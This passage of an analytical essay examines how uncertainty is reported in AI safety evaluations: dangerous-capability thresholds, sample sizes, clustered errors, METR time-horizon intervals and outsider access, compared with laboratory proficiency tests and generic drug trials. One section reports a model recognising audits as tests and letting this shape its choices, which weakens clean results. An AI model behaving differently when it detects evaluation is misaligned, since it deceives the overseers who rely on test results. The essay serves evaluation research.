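An interval matters less in such a judgement, because widening it no longer automatically turns a fail into a pass. This reduces the benefit of misreporting any one number. But an outsider can't work out which result would have changed the verdict, and can't score a phrase such as "very unlikely". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle.

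The new policy still has thresholds set by the developer. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified its threshold for AI research after readers found the wording about doubling the rate of progress unclear, and it updated the threshold again in the August Risk Report. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as able to help with known biological and chemical weapons (CB-1) but not novel ones (CB-2). It also reported that internal measures didn't show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

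Results from an earlier model show that passing an old limit now implies little. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a virology trial from the card. People using the model averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the best group's average score was 0.68, about 2.5 times the control group's 0.27. If the scales match those of the Opus 4.5 trial, the model passed both limits Anthropic had registered for that trial. Anthropic had called those limits a signal, and in September it still judged that the later Opus 5.5 fell short of the CB-2 threshold, which it defines differently from the old threshold.

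*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of two research exercises from the November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2, each with 16 participants. In the exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 participants thought they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. In the one on rare earths, 14 thought so. The 95% interval for 13 out of 16 is 54% to 96%, but there is no published limit to compare it with. Mowshowitz agrees that the model isn't over the CB-2 threshold, but wants to know what higher number would have put it there.

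Mowshowitz also disagrees with Anthropic's verdict that Mythos 5.2 hasn't crossed the threshold for speeding up AI research. The independent evaluator METR had just estimated that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If the threshold is a factor of 2, it falls within that range. In May 2025, Anthropic treated a result just below a threshold as a reason for stricter safeguards, but here it concluded that the model was below the threshold despite the uncertainty.

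### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has also treated uncertainty about biological risk as a reason for caution. Its *ChatGPT agent* system card reports no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, the company's definition of High capability. OpenAI treated the model as High anyway and switched on the matching safeguards. Its *GPT-5* system card applies the same reasoning.

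OpenAI's highest level, Critical, seems to work the other way round. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* reports that, in testing, two of the GPT-5.6 models could find software vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but couldn't go from start to finish without human help, so OpenAI rated them below Critical in cybersecurity. A rating based on failed attempts depends on how hard the developer tried, because a model is more likely to fail when its developer tries less hard. The width of an interval hardly matters once a model has demonstrated a dangerous ability. OpenAI concluded that the later GPT-6 Astra does meet the Critical threshold, and strengthened its protections.

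Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that automatically graded question sets made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biological-risk evaluations, compared with 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. One such set that Google used to test Gemini 2.5 Pro has 1,273 biology questions, so a score of 85% would have a 95% margin of error of only 2 percentage points.

That narrow margin does not account for the most important uncertainty, which is how a score relates to the ability to make a weapon. Ho and Berg consider a low score reassuring but a high one ambiguous, because question sets leave out many of the difficulties of real laboratory work. Models had already passed expert level on most of these tests, so the tests could no longer provide that reassurance. A trial with ten people working for two days has a much wider interval, but it measures something closer to the ability to make a weapon.

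### What a clean result proves

Developers often report that testers found no harmful answers. Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, calculates how far such a result should change someone's mind. The calculation compares the hypothesis that the harm rate is at some suspected level with the hypothesis that it is half that level. Evidence is measured in bits, and each bit doubles the odds in favour of one hypothesis.

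| Suspected harm rate | No harmful answers in 520 prompts | One harmful answer in 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8 bits for the lower rate | 2.8 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.1% | 0.38 bits for the lower rate | 0.63 bits for the suspected rate |
| 0.01% | 0.04 bits for the lower rate | 0.96 bits for the suspected rate |

Suppose an evaluator initially thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely. If the suspected rate is 1%, a clean result reduces the probability of that rate from 50% to about 7%. If the suspected rate is 0.1%, the probability falls only to about 44%, because we would expect few harmful answers in 520 prompts under either hypothesis.

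An evaluator would expect about five harmful answers in 520 prompts if the rate were 1%, and two or three if it were half that, so finding only one favours the lower rate. For rarer harms, finding one harmful answer is much stronger evidence than finding none.

Kaur used the same approach to audit eight public test suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts each. None could reliably show that a new model had halved a harm rate of 1%. The chance of detecting such an improvement ranged from 15% to 59%, and was 23% for AdvBench, a widely used suite of 520 harmful requests. Reaching an 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

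Judging a single model takes less data. Seven of the eight suites are large enough that a model with a 1% harm rate would have less than a 5% chance of a clean result, meaning no harmful responses. At a harm rate of 0.1%, that chance is 59% on AdvBench and 12% even on the largest suite. The harm rates in this audit are assumed rather than measured. The suites also don't all test the same thing. For example, the 250 XSTest prompts are safe requests that a model should answer.

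Skilled testers can get more evidence from fewer trials. Suppose a team of experts would get harmful answers from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign would then provide 3.2 bits of evidence for safety, about as much as 4,400 prompts that produce no harmful answers when the suspected rate is 0.1%. If the team would succeed with 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones, five failed campaigns would provide only 2.9 bits. Readers therefore can't judge the strength of the evidence from the number of trials without knowing both success rates.

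Evaluators can measure the first of those rates by trying the procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed with them. Counting each prompt in a campaign as a separate trial would exaggerate the evidence, because each prompt depends on earlier replies.

A clean result is even weaker evidence of safety if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a substantive choice, in 43% of its automated audit conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic estimates neither the size nor the direction of the effect on behaviour. Running more of the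 same tests would narrow the interval around the measured failure rate but would not reduce the error caused by this effect.

### How much developers report

A reader needs the number of trials and the number of harmful answers to recalculate an interval. Kaur looked for both in nine public documents from frontier developers and found exact figures for only one harm rate. When many prompts are variants of the same template, the reader also needs to know how strongly the results of related prompts were correlated, which none of the nine documents reported. Kaur calls this review preliminary, and nine documents are too few to say much about the whole industry.

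Even a published margin can be hard to interpret. Anthropic tested Opus 4's refusals with "tens of thousands" of prompts. With 20,000 independent prompts, the 95% margin on a rate of 98.43% would be about 0.17 points, but the system card gives 0.30. The larger margin might be correct, because Anthropic used prompts in several languages and translations of one request aren't independent, but readers can't check this. In a related test, Opus 4 in extended thinking mode wrongly refused 0.02% (± 0.05%) of harmless requests, a range that includes impossible negative rates.

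AI developers also score low on broader measures of openness. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites a transparency index on which developers averaged 40 out of 100 in 2025. No major developer adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. The index covers much more than statistics, so it doesn't show how many developers report intervals.

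Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a rule for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that would make missing evidence count against the developer. Authors would publish their test materials or, if those were too dangerous to release, show them to confidential reviewers. If they could do neither, they could still report their results but couldn't use them to argue that a model is below a threshold or safe to release.

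Some developers published no results to assess. Ho and Berg compared eight companies in June 2025 and found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for biological risk. Anthropic had reported ten such evaluations for Opus 4, and OpenAI had reported four for o3 and o4-mini.

### Small for cost or small for advantage

Ho and Berg point out that developers have an incentive to test too little, because finding a danger leads to extra safety work. None of these documents shows that a developer deliberately chose a small sample to get a better verdict, and most of the small samples have a simpler explanation.

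Anthropic used tens of thousands of prompts when a program could grade the answers, 33 questions when experts had to grade them, and 8 to 10 people per group when each participant worked for up to two days. Sample size fell as each result took more human work. The smallest groups were in a trial where uncertainty counted against Anthropic, so it is unlikely to have kept them small for its own advantage.

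Cost doesn't explain every omission, though. A developer knows how many people took part in its trial and what its ± means, and could publish both at no extra cost. Kaur makes the same point about a proposed reporting template, most of which a laboratory could fill in from data it already has. Ho and Berg accept that some details could help an attacker, but doubt that this explains all the omissions. A group size hardly seems dangerous to publish, and may be missing because of carelessness or because nobody required it.

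Evidence that a developer deliberately chose a small sample would have to come from records made before the test. A system card gives the sample size the developer used, but not the size it planned or could have used. If developers registered their sample sizes and reasons in advance, as Anthropic did with the limits for its virology trial, outsiders could see whether samples shrank on the tests where uncertainty helps the developer.

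The effort required is a weaker excuse for a small sample in the staff survey than in the other evaluations. At least 12 of the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code didn't take part, and asking them would have taken a few dozen hours of their time. But even if all 12 had voted yes, the total would have been 12 out of 30, and under Anthropic's rule the survey would still have counted in the model's favour.

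## Estimating an evaluation's variance without the developer

An outsider can recalculate the confidence interval for a simple test from two published counts, but most AI tests are more complicated. A developer may write ten versions of each prompt, have a language model grade the answers, or use one set of instructions throughout. The usual standard error formula ignores the uncertainty these choices add.

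### Where the spread comes from

Suppose a test has g groups of related questions, such as variants of one template, with m questions in each group and k answers to each question. The variance of the average score is

variance = B/g + W/(g × m) + A/(g × m × k)

Here B is the variance between groups, W the variance between questions in the same group, and A the variance between answers to the same question. Collecting more answers reduces only the last term, but adding groups reduces all three. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) uses a version that also allows for drawing questions from a limited pool.

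| Source of spread | Does the usual formula include it? | How an outsider can estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Yes, if they are unrelated | Compare scores across questions |
| Similarity of related questions | No | Compare scores across groups |
| Randomness in the answers | Yes, with one answer per question | Ask each question several times |
| Wording of the instructions | No | Repeat the test with other wordings |
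| Random seed used in training | No | Train the model again |
| Mistakes by the grader | No | Have people re-grade a sample |
| Choice of human participants | Only if each person counts as one observation | Compare scores across people |

The wording of the instructions can matter more than everything else in the table. In Moon's experiment on abstention, adding one line to the instructions raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%, and asking more questions would not have averaged out that difference. The training seed, which determines the random choices made during training, matters for claims about a training method, but an evaluator judging one finished model can ignore it.

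Repeating a test is the simplest check. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, reports that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models. But repeated runs measure only the randomness in the answers, and a developer can remove that by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. In Miller's example with true-or-false questions, doing this triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. At temperature zero, a developer that reported only the spread between runs would report no uncertainty.

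Grading errors can shift the result as well as widen the interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against calculating intervals directly from a language model's grades, and offers software that corrects them using a technique called prediction-powered inference. Suppose a language model grades 1,000 answers and flags 3% as harmful. People re-grade a random 100 of them and find two harmful answers that it missed. The corrected rate is 3% + 2% = 5%, and its variance is

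variance = (variance of the model's grades)/1,000 + (variance of the corrections)/100

The margin grows from 1.1 points to about 2.9. A chatbot that seemed safely below a 5% limit is now at the limit. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 answers that people checked.

### 500 questions in 50 groups

If ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, grouping widens the interval by a factor of

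√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a developer tests its chatbot with 500 prompts, ten variants of each of 50 templates. The table shows the 95% interval for two measured harm rates. The correlations come from real benchmarks. The third correlation is the value that would produce the correction Miller found on MGSM, a set of math questions each asked in ten languages.

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Widening | 8% measured | 3% measured |
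|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unrelated questions | 1.00 | 5.6% to 10.4% | 1.5% to 4.5% |
| 0.04 | Programming tasks from the same project (Qiu) | 1.17 | 5.2% to 10.8% | 1.3% to 4.7% |
| 0.28 | One question in ten languages (Miller) | 1.88 | 3.5% to 12.5% | 0.2% to 5.8% |
| 0.74 | Variants of a mathematics template (Qiu) | 2.77 | 1.4% to 14.6% | 0% to 7.1% |

At the highest correlation, the 500 prompts carry about as much information as 65 unrelated ones. (Qiu averaged 16 answers per problem to get that figure. With one answer each, the correlation would be lower, and nobody knows in advance how similar harmful answers within a group will be.)

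With a limit of 5%, the correction changes both verdicts in the bottom two rows. The chatbot with a measured rate of 8% now passes under the "fail only if" rule, and the one with 3% now fails under the "pass only if" rule. Anyone using an independent estimate therefore also has to decide who bears the burden of proof. Under the "fail only if" rule, a developer could make passing easier by writing fewer templates, because the evaluator's correction would then widen the interval more.

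Using 1,000 variants of each template instead of ten would reduce the margin at the highest correlation only from 6.6 points to 6.5.

An evaluator with the score for each question can calculate the interval without knowing ρ:

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over groups of (sum of deviations in the group)²)

A deviation is a question's score minus the average score. A group of questions adds little to the total if its deviations mostly cancel, and a lot if they all have the same sign. Miller found that clustering widened intervals by 10% on RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, but tripled them on DROP, which has about 16.

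### When there are too few questions or groups

The formulas so far work badly on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 tests with 3 to 100 questions and known true scores. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. On a real 20-question test of tool use, some intervals extended beyond 100% and others had zero width.

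The bootstrap, a common alternative, did no better. An evaluator using it draws questions at random from the test, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score. The evaluator does this thousands of times and reports the range of the middle 95% of the scores. If all ten answers in a test are harmless, every redrawn test also has a harm rate of zero, so the reported range has no width.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which stays within 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every rate as equally likely. If all ten of ten answers are harmless, the Bayesian interval for the rate of harmful answers runs from 0.2% to 28.5%.

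A hierarchical Bayesian model extends this to related questions. Each group has its own rate, which varies around an overall rate, and a parameter d controls how similar the groups are:

group rate ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

Here θ is the overall rate, and the correlation within a group is 1/(1 + d). The model estimates θ and d together, so its interval for θ accounts for uncertainty about how strongly the questions are related. With few groups, the data provide little information about d and the result depends on its prior, so the evaluator should choose that prior.

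Qiu measured how often intervals miss the true score when a test's items come from few groups. In one experiment with 100 mathematics problems per test, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The usual intervals had about the same width in both cases, but with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time. Redrawing whole templates in the bootstrap raised this to 85%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made of programming tasks from 12 software projects, intervals from the same method contained the true score 53% of the time with tasks from two projects and 0% with tasks from one, because every redraw returned the same project.

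An evaluator can get the missing information from other systems. Qiu used the public results of ten systems on SWE-bench Verified to predict how much concentrating the tasks in a few projects would increase the spread for 119 others. With two or more projects, the prediction was within 3% of the median result, and intervals widened by the predicted amount contained the true score 94% to 95% of the time. The prediction can be further off for a particular system, but the evaluator needs nothing from that system's developer. A developer who reported a different figure would need a good reason for the difference.

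### Narrower intervals from the same data

Independent estimation can also narrow an interval. If two models answer the same questions, the evaluator can compare them question by question:

standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores. In the earlier equivalence test with 100 prompts per chatbot, the 90% interval extended 5.1 points either way. If both chatbots had answered the same prompts and their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would have extended only 3.6 points. A developer that wants two models to look alike therefore benefits from using different prompts or publishing only the averages.

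*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that a score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions. The usual formula gives confidence intervals that are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so whoever writes an acceptance rule has to specify which one it uses. For safety, generalized accuracy is nearly always the relevant one, because users won't limit themselves to the test prompts.

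NIST tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks and estimated generalized accuracy with mixed models, which give each question its own difficulty. The intervals were narrower than those from simple averages, but the method requires more assumptions. It also shows what extra data would help most. The models scored about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems. On the set that used small tables, they answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others, so more questions would help most. On the set that used logical arguments, they were less consistent on each question, so more answers per question would help most.

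### METR's intervals on task length

METR, an independent evaluator, publishes some of the most closely studied intervals in AI. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of a software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) models the chance of completing a task that takes people time t as

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families. METR calculates the interval with a hierarchical bootstrap:

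1. Draw families at random, with repeats allowed.
2. Draw tasks from each of those families.
3. Draw from the model's attempts at each of those tasks.
4. Calculate the time horizon again, repeat the whole process many times, and take the middle 95% of the results.

METR's time-horizon estimates have very wide intervals. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a METR researcher puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is this wide because the suite has few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Adding tasks helps narrow the intervals. When METR expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number lasting at least eight hours, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate (METR, 2026).

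If a regulator set a limit of 40 hours, whether Opus 4.6 met it would depend entirely on who had the burden of proof, even though Anthropic did not help calculate the interval.

Even these intervals leave things out:

| Source of uncertainty | In METR's interval? | Effect on recent models' time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Yes | Often a factor of 2 either way |
| Shape of the success curve | No | Up to 35% lower |
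| Errors in the human working times | No | Perhaps 30% lower, possibly 0% to 60% |
| Leaving out the public tasks | No | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for others |

METR found that reasonable alternatives mostly stayed within the published intervals. But all the omitted effects in the table lower the estimate, so widening the interval around the same number would represent them poorly.

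METR publishes its code and data, and outsiders have used them to check its work. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in the human times, which widened the intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, the opposite direction from METR's estimate of the effect of errors in the human times. The doubling time of the time horizons was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every variation.

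*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. Tasks of 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so extending a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The new estimates predicted held-out results better under proper scoring rules.

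The largest disagreement is about the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. METR found that other curves could double its figures for recent models. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian re-analysis, estimates that those figures are about ten times too high. METR's figures describe a task of typical difficulty, but the hardest tasks of a given length greatly reduce the success rate. The re-analysis acknowledges that its own intervals are too narrow because not all the raw human times were available. ErnestScribbler also asks METR for more of that data.

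### Taking choices away from the developer

An evaluator can set a minimum sample size, but it should specify the number of prompt groups, such as templates, as well as the number of prompts. If a rule required 500 prompts but set no minimum for templates, a developer could meet it with 50 templates or with five.

An evaluator can also fix the tolerance. With a limit of 5%, for example, it might fail every chatbot with a measured rate above 4%, whatever interval the developer reports. Schemes that compare laboratories often fix their tolerances in a similar way. A fixed tolerance is fair only if the sample is large enough for it, so it needs a rule for sample size as well.

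*Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes collecting more answers until the uncertainty interval reaches a width chosen in advance. This rule gives a developer much less room to skew the result than stopping when the result looks good. It still needs a minimum sample size, because small tests can produce zero-width intervals.

Keeping test questions private stops a developer from training on them. About 85% of METR's tasks are private. When METR left out the public ones, its estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7, which might suggest that the model had seen the public tasks in training. Because those tasks were public, METR had to ask Anthropic, which said it had not trained on them. METR suspects that the model is just good at the few optimisation tasks responsible for the difference.

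The last choice to take away from the developer is how to analyze the results. METR tried about a dozen ways of fitting Opus 4.6's results, and the reasonable ones gave time horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. A developer that could choose among them afterwards could get a more favorable estimate, even if every option were defensible. Registering the analysis beforehand prevents this, provided that the plan allows for correcting mistakes. In March 2026, METR fixed an error in its method that had inflated recent models' time horizons, lowering some by as much as 20%.

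### What outsiders are allowed to see

Outside evaluators can test public models with their own questions, but they need a developer's permission for unreleased models and internal data. Developers that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to providing some of this access by having qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk. Developers may skip this testing if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none.

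Illinois's governor signed a law on 6 July 2026 that will require independent audits of AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An earlier text, the engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires yearly audits from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result.

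The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict notes and copying, which would make it awkward to re-analyse thousands of test scores. The audit covers compliance with the law, including the developer's own safety framework, but the bill doesn't require anyone to recalculate an uncertainty interval. If the developer promised a minimum sample size or a registered analysis in its framework, however, the auditor could check whether it kept that promise.

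NIST's guidance on running tests is voluntary. NIST invited comments on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* until the end of March 2026.

### Cost, secrecy and behaviour under test

Independent testing is slow: METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes about 1,000 runs per model, with six attempts at each task, and at least one to two weeks of work. In May 2026, METR had no figures for GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 or Claude Opus 4.7, and considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Longer tasks would help, but people have to spend days completing them first. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure".

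Cost is a weaker objection to recalculating the interval for a test that a developer has already run. The recalculation takes a table of scores with a group label for each question, and Qiu's method needs only results that other developers have already published.

Secrecy is harder to overcome. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal records. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it could use, which includes computing budgets, test scores of unreleased models and interviews with staff. Including the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up in progress from about 1.7 to 1.9. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had the right to disclose that redactions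 had affected its findings, so readers know that evidence is missing, but they can't recalculate METR's range of roughly 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up.

An outside evaluator has no better protection than a developer against a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Repeating the test doesn't correct the resulting error, and private questions don't help if the model can identify them as test questions. The evaluator could compare the test results with a random sample of ordinary conversations, but it would have to ask the developer for that sample.

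## Laboratory comparisons and generic drug trials

Outsiders who evaluate an AI model often have to ask its developer for data. Chemists partly avoid this problem with proficiency tests, in which an organiser divides a batch of material, such as river water, into near-identical portions and sends one to each of many laboratories. The laboratories measure the same quantity, such as the amount of lead, without knowing the right answer. The organiser scores each result by its distance from a reference value.

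The Royal Society of Chemistry's *How to combine proficiency test results with your own uncertainty estimate* (2000) notes that accreditation agencies usually expect laboratories to take part in proficiency tests and do well, and that laboratories cite their scores when bidding for work. Thompson, Ellison and Wood (2006), in *The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories*, warn that this pushes analysts to excel in the test instead of using it to check their routine work. Laboratories generally know which sample is the test, and organisers can rarely detect extra effort spent on it.

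### The z, zeta and En scores

ISO (2015), in a standard on the statistics of these comparisons, describes three scores that divide a laboratory's error by different amounts:

- z = error / σ
- zeta = error / √(u² + u_ref²)
- En = error / √(U² + U_ref²)

The error is the laboratory's result minus the reference value. The organiser sets the tolerance σ, ideally based on what customers need. The laboratory reports u, the standard uncertainty of its result. The standard uncertainty of the reference value is u_ref. U and U_ref are the corresponding expanded uncertainties, usually twice as large, and serve as approximate 95% margins.

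A z or zeta score with an absolute value of up to 2 is acceptable, one between 2 and 3 is a warning, and one of 3 or more is a fail. Eurachem gives the same thresholds for the standard's 2022 edition. An En score passes if it is below 1.

Suppose a laboratory's result is 5 units too high, the reference value has an expanded uncertainty of 1, and the organiser's tolerance is 2.

| Expanded uncertainty that the laboratory reports | z | zeta | En |
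|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 (warning) | 4.47 (fail) | 2.24 (fail) |
| 6 | 2.5 (warning) | 1.64 (pass) | 0.82 (pass) |

The measurement has the same error in both rows. Any reported uncertainty above 4.9 would produce a passing En score, while the z score stays at 2.5 whatever uncertainty the laboratory reports. ISO therefore warns that a good En score indicates success only if the uncertainties are valid and the error is small enough for the laboratory's customers. A customer who needs results within 3 units can't use a laboratory that is off by 5, even if it reports an uncertainty of 6.

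A z score gives this protection only if the tolerance, σ, doesn't depend on the laboratories. Some organisers use the spread of the participants' results as σ. Thompson and colleagues point out that about 95% of participants then get an acceptable score in every round, however imprecise they all are.

Organisers can benefit from noise too. Before a test, an organiser checks that its portions are alike by analysing ten or more of them twice each. It treats them as alike unless they differ by clearly more than measurement error allows, so an imprecise method makes an uneven batch more likely to pass. Even one wildly wrong reading has this effect, because it makes the measurement error look larger. The 1993 version of the protocol set no numerical limit for the method's precision. Thompson and colleagues recommend keeping the method's standard deviation below half of σ.

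### What laboratories report

In Finland, organisers of comparisons between environmental laboratories have asked for uncertainty estimates since 2000. The laboratories often understated their uncertainty, and some overstated it.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has also calculated both z and zeta scores since 2000. Its organisers noticed that laboratories reporting extremely large uncertainties got acceptable zeta scores even when their z scores were unacceptable. *Is the z score sufficient to assess participants’ performance in proficiency testing?* (2022) gives examples of the opposite problem. In a 2018 test for zinc in a liquid that imitates food, 6 of 46 laboratories had errors too large for their stated uncertainty, and 3 of those 6 had acceptable z scores. In a 2019 test for genetically modified soybean in pig feed, 16 of 67 laboratories had errors too large for their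 stated uncertainty, and 12 of those 16 had acceptable z scores. An organiser who looked only at z scores would have missed 15 of these 22 cases.

These counts don't show anyone's motives. ISO notes that a laboratory may leave out a source of uncertainty or count the same source more than once. A poor zeta score can also result from a bad measurement.

### Checking the reported uncertainty

Comparing the z and zeta scores helps to separate these explanations. If a laboratory's z scores are repeatedly 3 or more but its zeta scores are below 2, it may be estimating its uncertainty correctly but measuring too imprecisely for the scheme. If both scores repeatedly exceed 3, its uncertainty estimate is missing something important. Thompson and colleagues add that a laboratory whose zeta scores stay very low over time may be overstating its uncertainty.

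That last check is slow. Suppose a laboratory always reports twice its real uncertainty, each round gives one measurement, and the reference value is almost exact. Detecting the exaggeration with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of a miss would take about 12 rounds, or four years at three rounds a year.

Plausibility limits on the reported uncertainty work faster. The Joint Research Centre's organisers assumed that a realistic standard uncertainty is no smaller than that of the reference value and no larger than the tolerance, σ. In the example, an expanded uncertainty of 6 corresponds to a standard uncertainty of 3, which exceeds the tolerance of 2, so the organiser would question it. The largest expanded uncertainty the laboratory could report without being questioned is 4, which gives a zeta score of 2.43. That score is still a warning, so the limit removes most of the benefit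 of overstating the uncertainty.

ISO's standard suggests a looser upper limit of 1.5 times the spread of the participants' results. If that spread were also 2, the limit would be 3, and the laboratory's reported uncertainty would fall just within it. ISO treats these limits only as indicators, since they can flag a correct uncertainty or miss a wrong one.

The 2022 paper combines all these checks in a chart called the Naji2 plot. The horizontal axis shows each laboratory's z score, and the vertical axis shows the uncertainty it reported. Curves mark where the zeta score reaches 2 and 3, and sloping lines mark the range of plausible uncertainties. If the laboratory in the example reports an uncertainty of 6 instead of 2, its point moves straight up, out of the area where the zeta score fails and into the area for implausibly large uncertainties. Correcting the measurement would move the point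 sideways, towards zero.

### Should organisers use these estimates at all?

Only a few organisers ask for uncertainties, so most can't draw such a chart. Thompson and colleagues advise against issuing zeta scores without a special reason. A score of −3.7 could come from a large error with a large stated uncertainty or a small error with a small one, and the organiser can't judge whether the stated uncertainty suits the laboratory's customers. The Royal Society of Chemistry likewise thinks organisers shouldn't calculate zeta scores from submitted uncertainties, because they would have "no control" over whether those were appropriate. It also recommends against En scores, partly because they use the laboratory's own uncertainty instead of the uncertainty its customers can accept. If a customer's needs differ from the scheme's tolerance, the Society suggests that the laboratory calculate its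 own score using a justifiable tolerance that fits those needs.

Heydorn (2008), in *The application of data from proficiency testing to laboratory accreditation*, argues the opposite, using results from a test for lead in water. Heydorn is concerned about laboratories that understate their uncertainty and still pass, because customers then draw wrong conclusions from their results. Heydorn proposes using En scores with the most precise reference value possible.

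Suppose a laboratory's result is off by 3 units and it claims a margin of 1. With a tolerance of 2, its z score is 1.5, which is acceptable. If the reference value has an expanded uncertainty of 1, the laboratory's En score is 2.12, and it clearly fails. But if the reference uncertainty is 4, the En score is only 0.73, and the false claim passes. The reference value needs to be precise because its uncertainty lowers the En score just as the laboratory's does.

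A laboratory that understates its uncertainty gets a worse En score, but one that overstates it gets a better score. A fixed tolerance limits the size of the error but doesn't check the reported uncertainty. An organiser who wants to guard against both large errors and understated uncertainty needs both scores, plus an upper limit on the uncertainty a laboratory can report. According to a NIST guide to statistical software, ISO's standard lets zeta scores replace z scores only when there is an effective system for validating the laboratories' uncertainty estimates.

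Accreditation bodies can provide part of that system by checking whether the uncertainty a laboratory reports in a test is consistent with the one in its accreditation. A laboratory accredited for a margin of 2 would then have to explain why it reported 6.

### How a generic drug shows that it matches the original

In generic drug trials, the company applying for approval runs the experiment. A generic is bioequivalent to the original product if the body absorbs the two so similarly that their effects should be essentially the same. *Bioequivalence* (Schall and Endrenyi, 2010) traces public concern about bioequivalence to the early 1970s, when a manufacturing change at a British company unintentionally made one brand of digoxin, a heart drug, more readily absorbed.

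In a typical trial, healthy volunteers take the generic and the original at different times, and the company measures the drug in their blood. It compares the peak concentration and the total exposure over time. For each measure, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic to the original must lie entirely between 80% and 125%. This equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the company, so a noisy trial normally makes approval harder.

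For some drugs, blood levels vary a lot even when the same person takes the same product twice. Regulators call a drug highly variable if this within-person variation is above about 30% of the average. BEBAC, a Vienna consultancy, calculates that if the variation is 60%, a company would need 382 volunteers to have a 90% chance of passing with a generic whose true average blood level is 90% of the original's. Schall and Endrenyi note that under typical conditions such a drug might not even pass a comparison with itself. The main argument for giving highly variable drugs wider limits is that most of them are safe and effective over a wide range of doses.

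### Limits that widen with the original's variability

European regulators widen the limits for peak concentration according to how variable the original is. Schütz, Labes and Wolfsegger (2022), in *Critical Remarks on Reference-Scaled Average Bioequivalence*, give the formula:

limits = exp(±0.760 × s), where s = √ln(1 + CV²)

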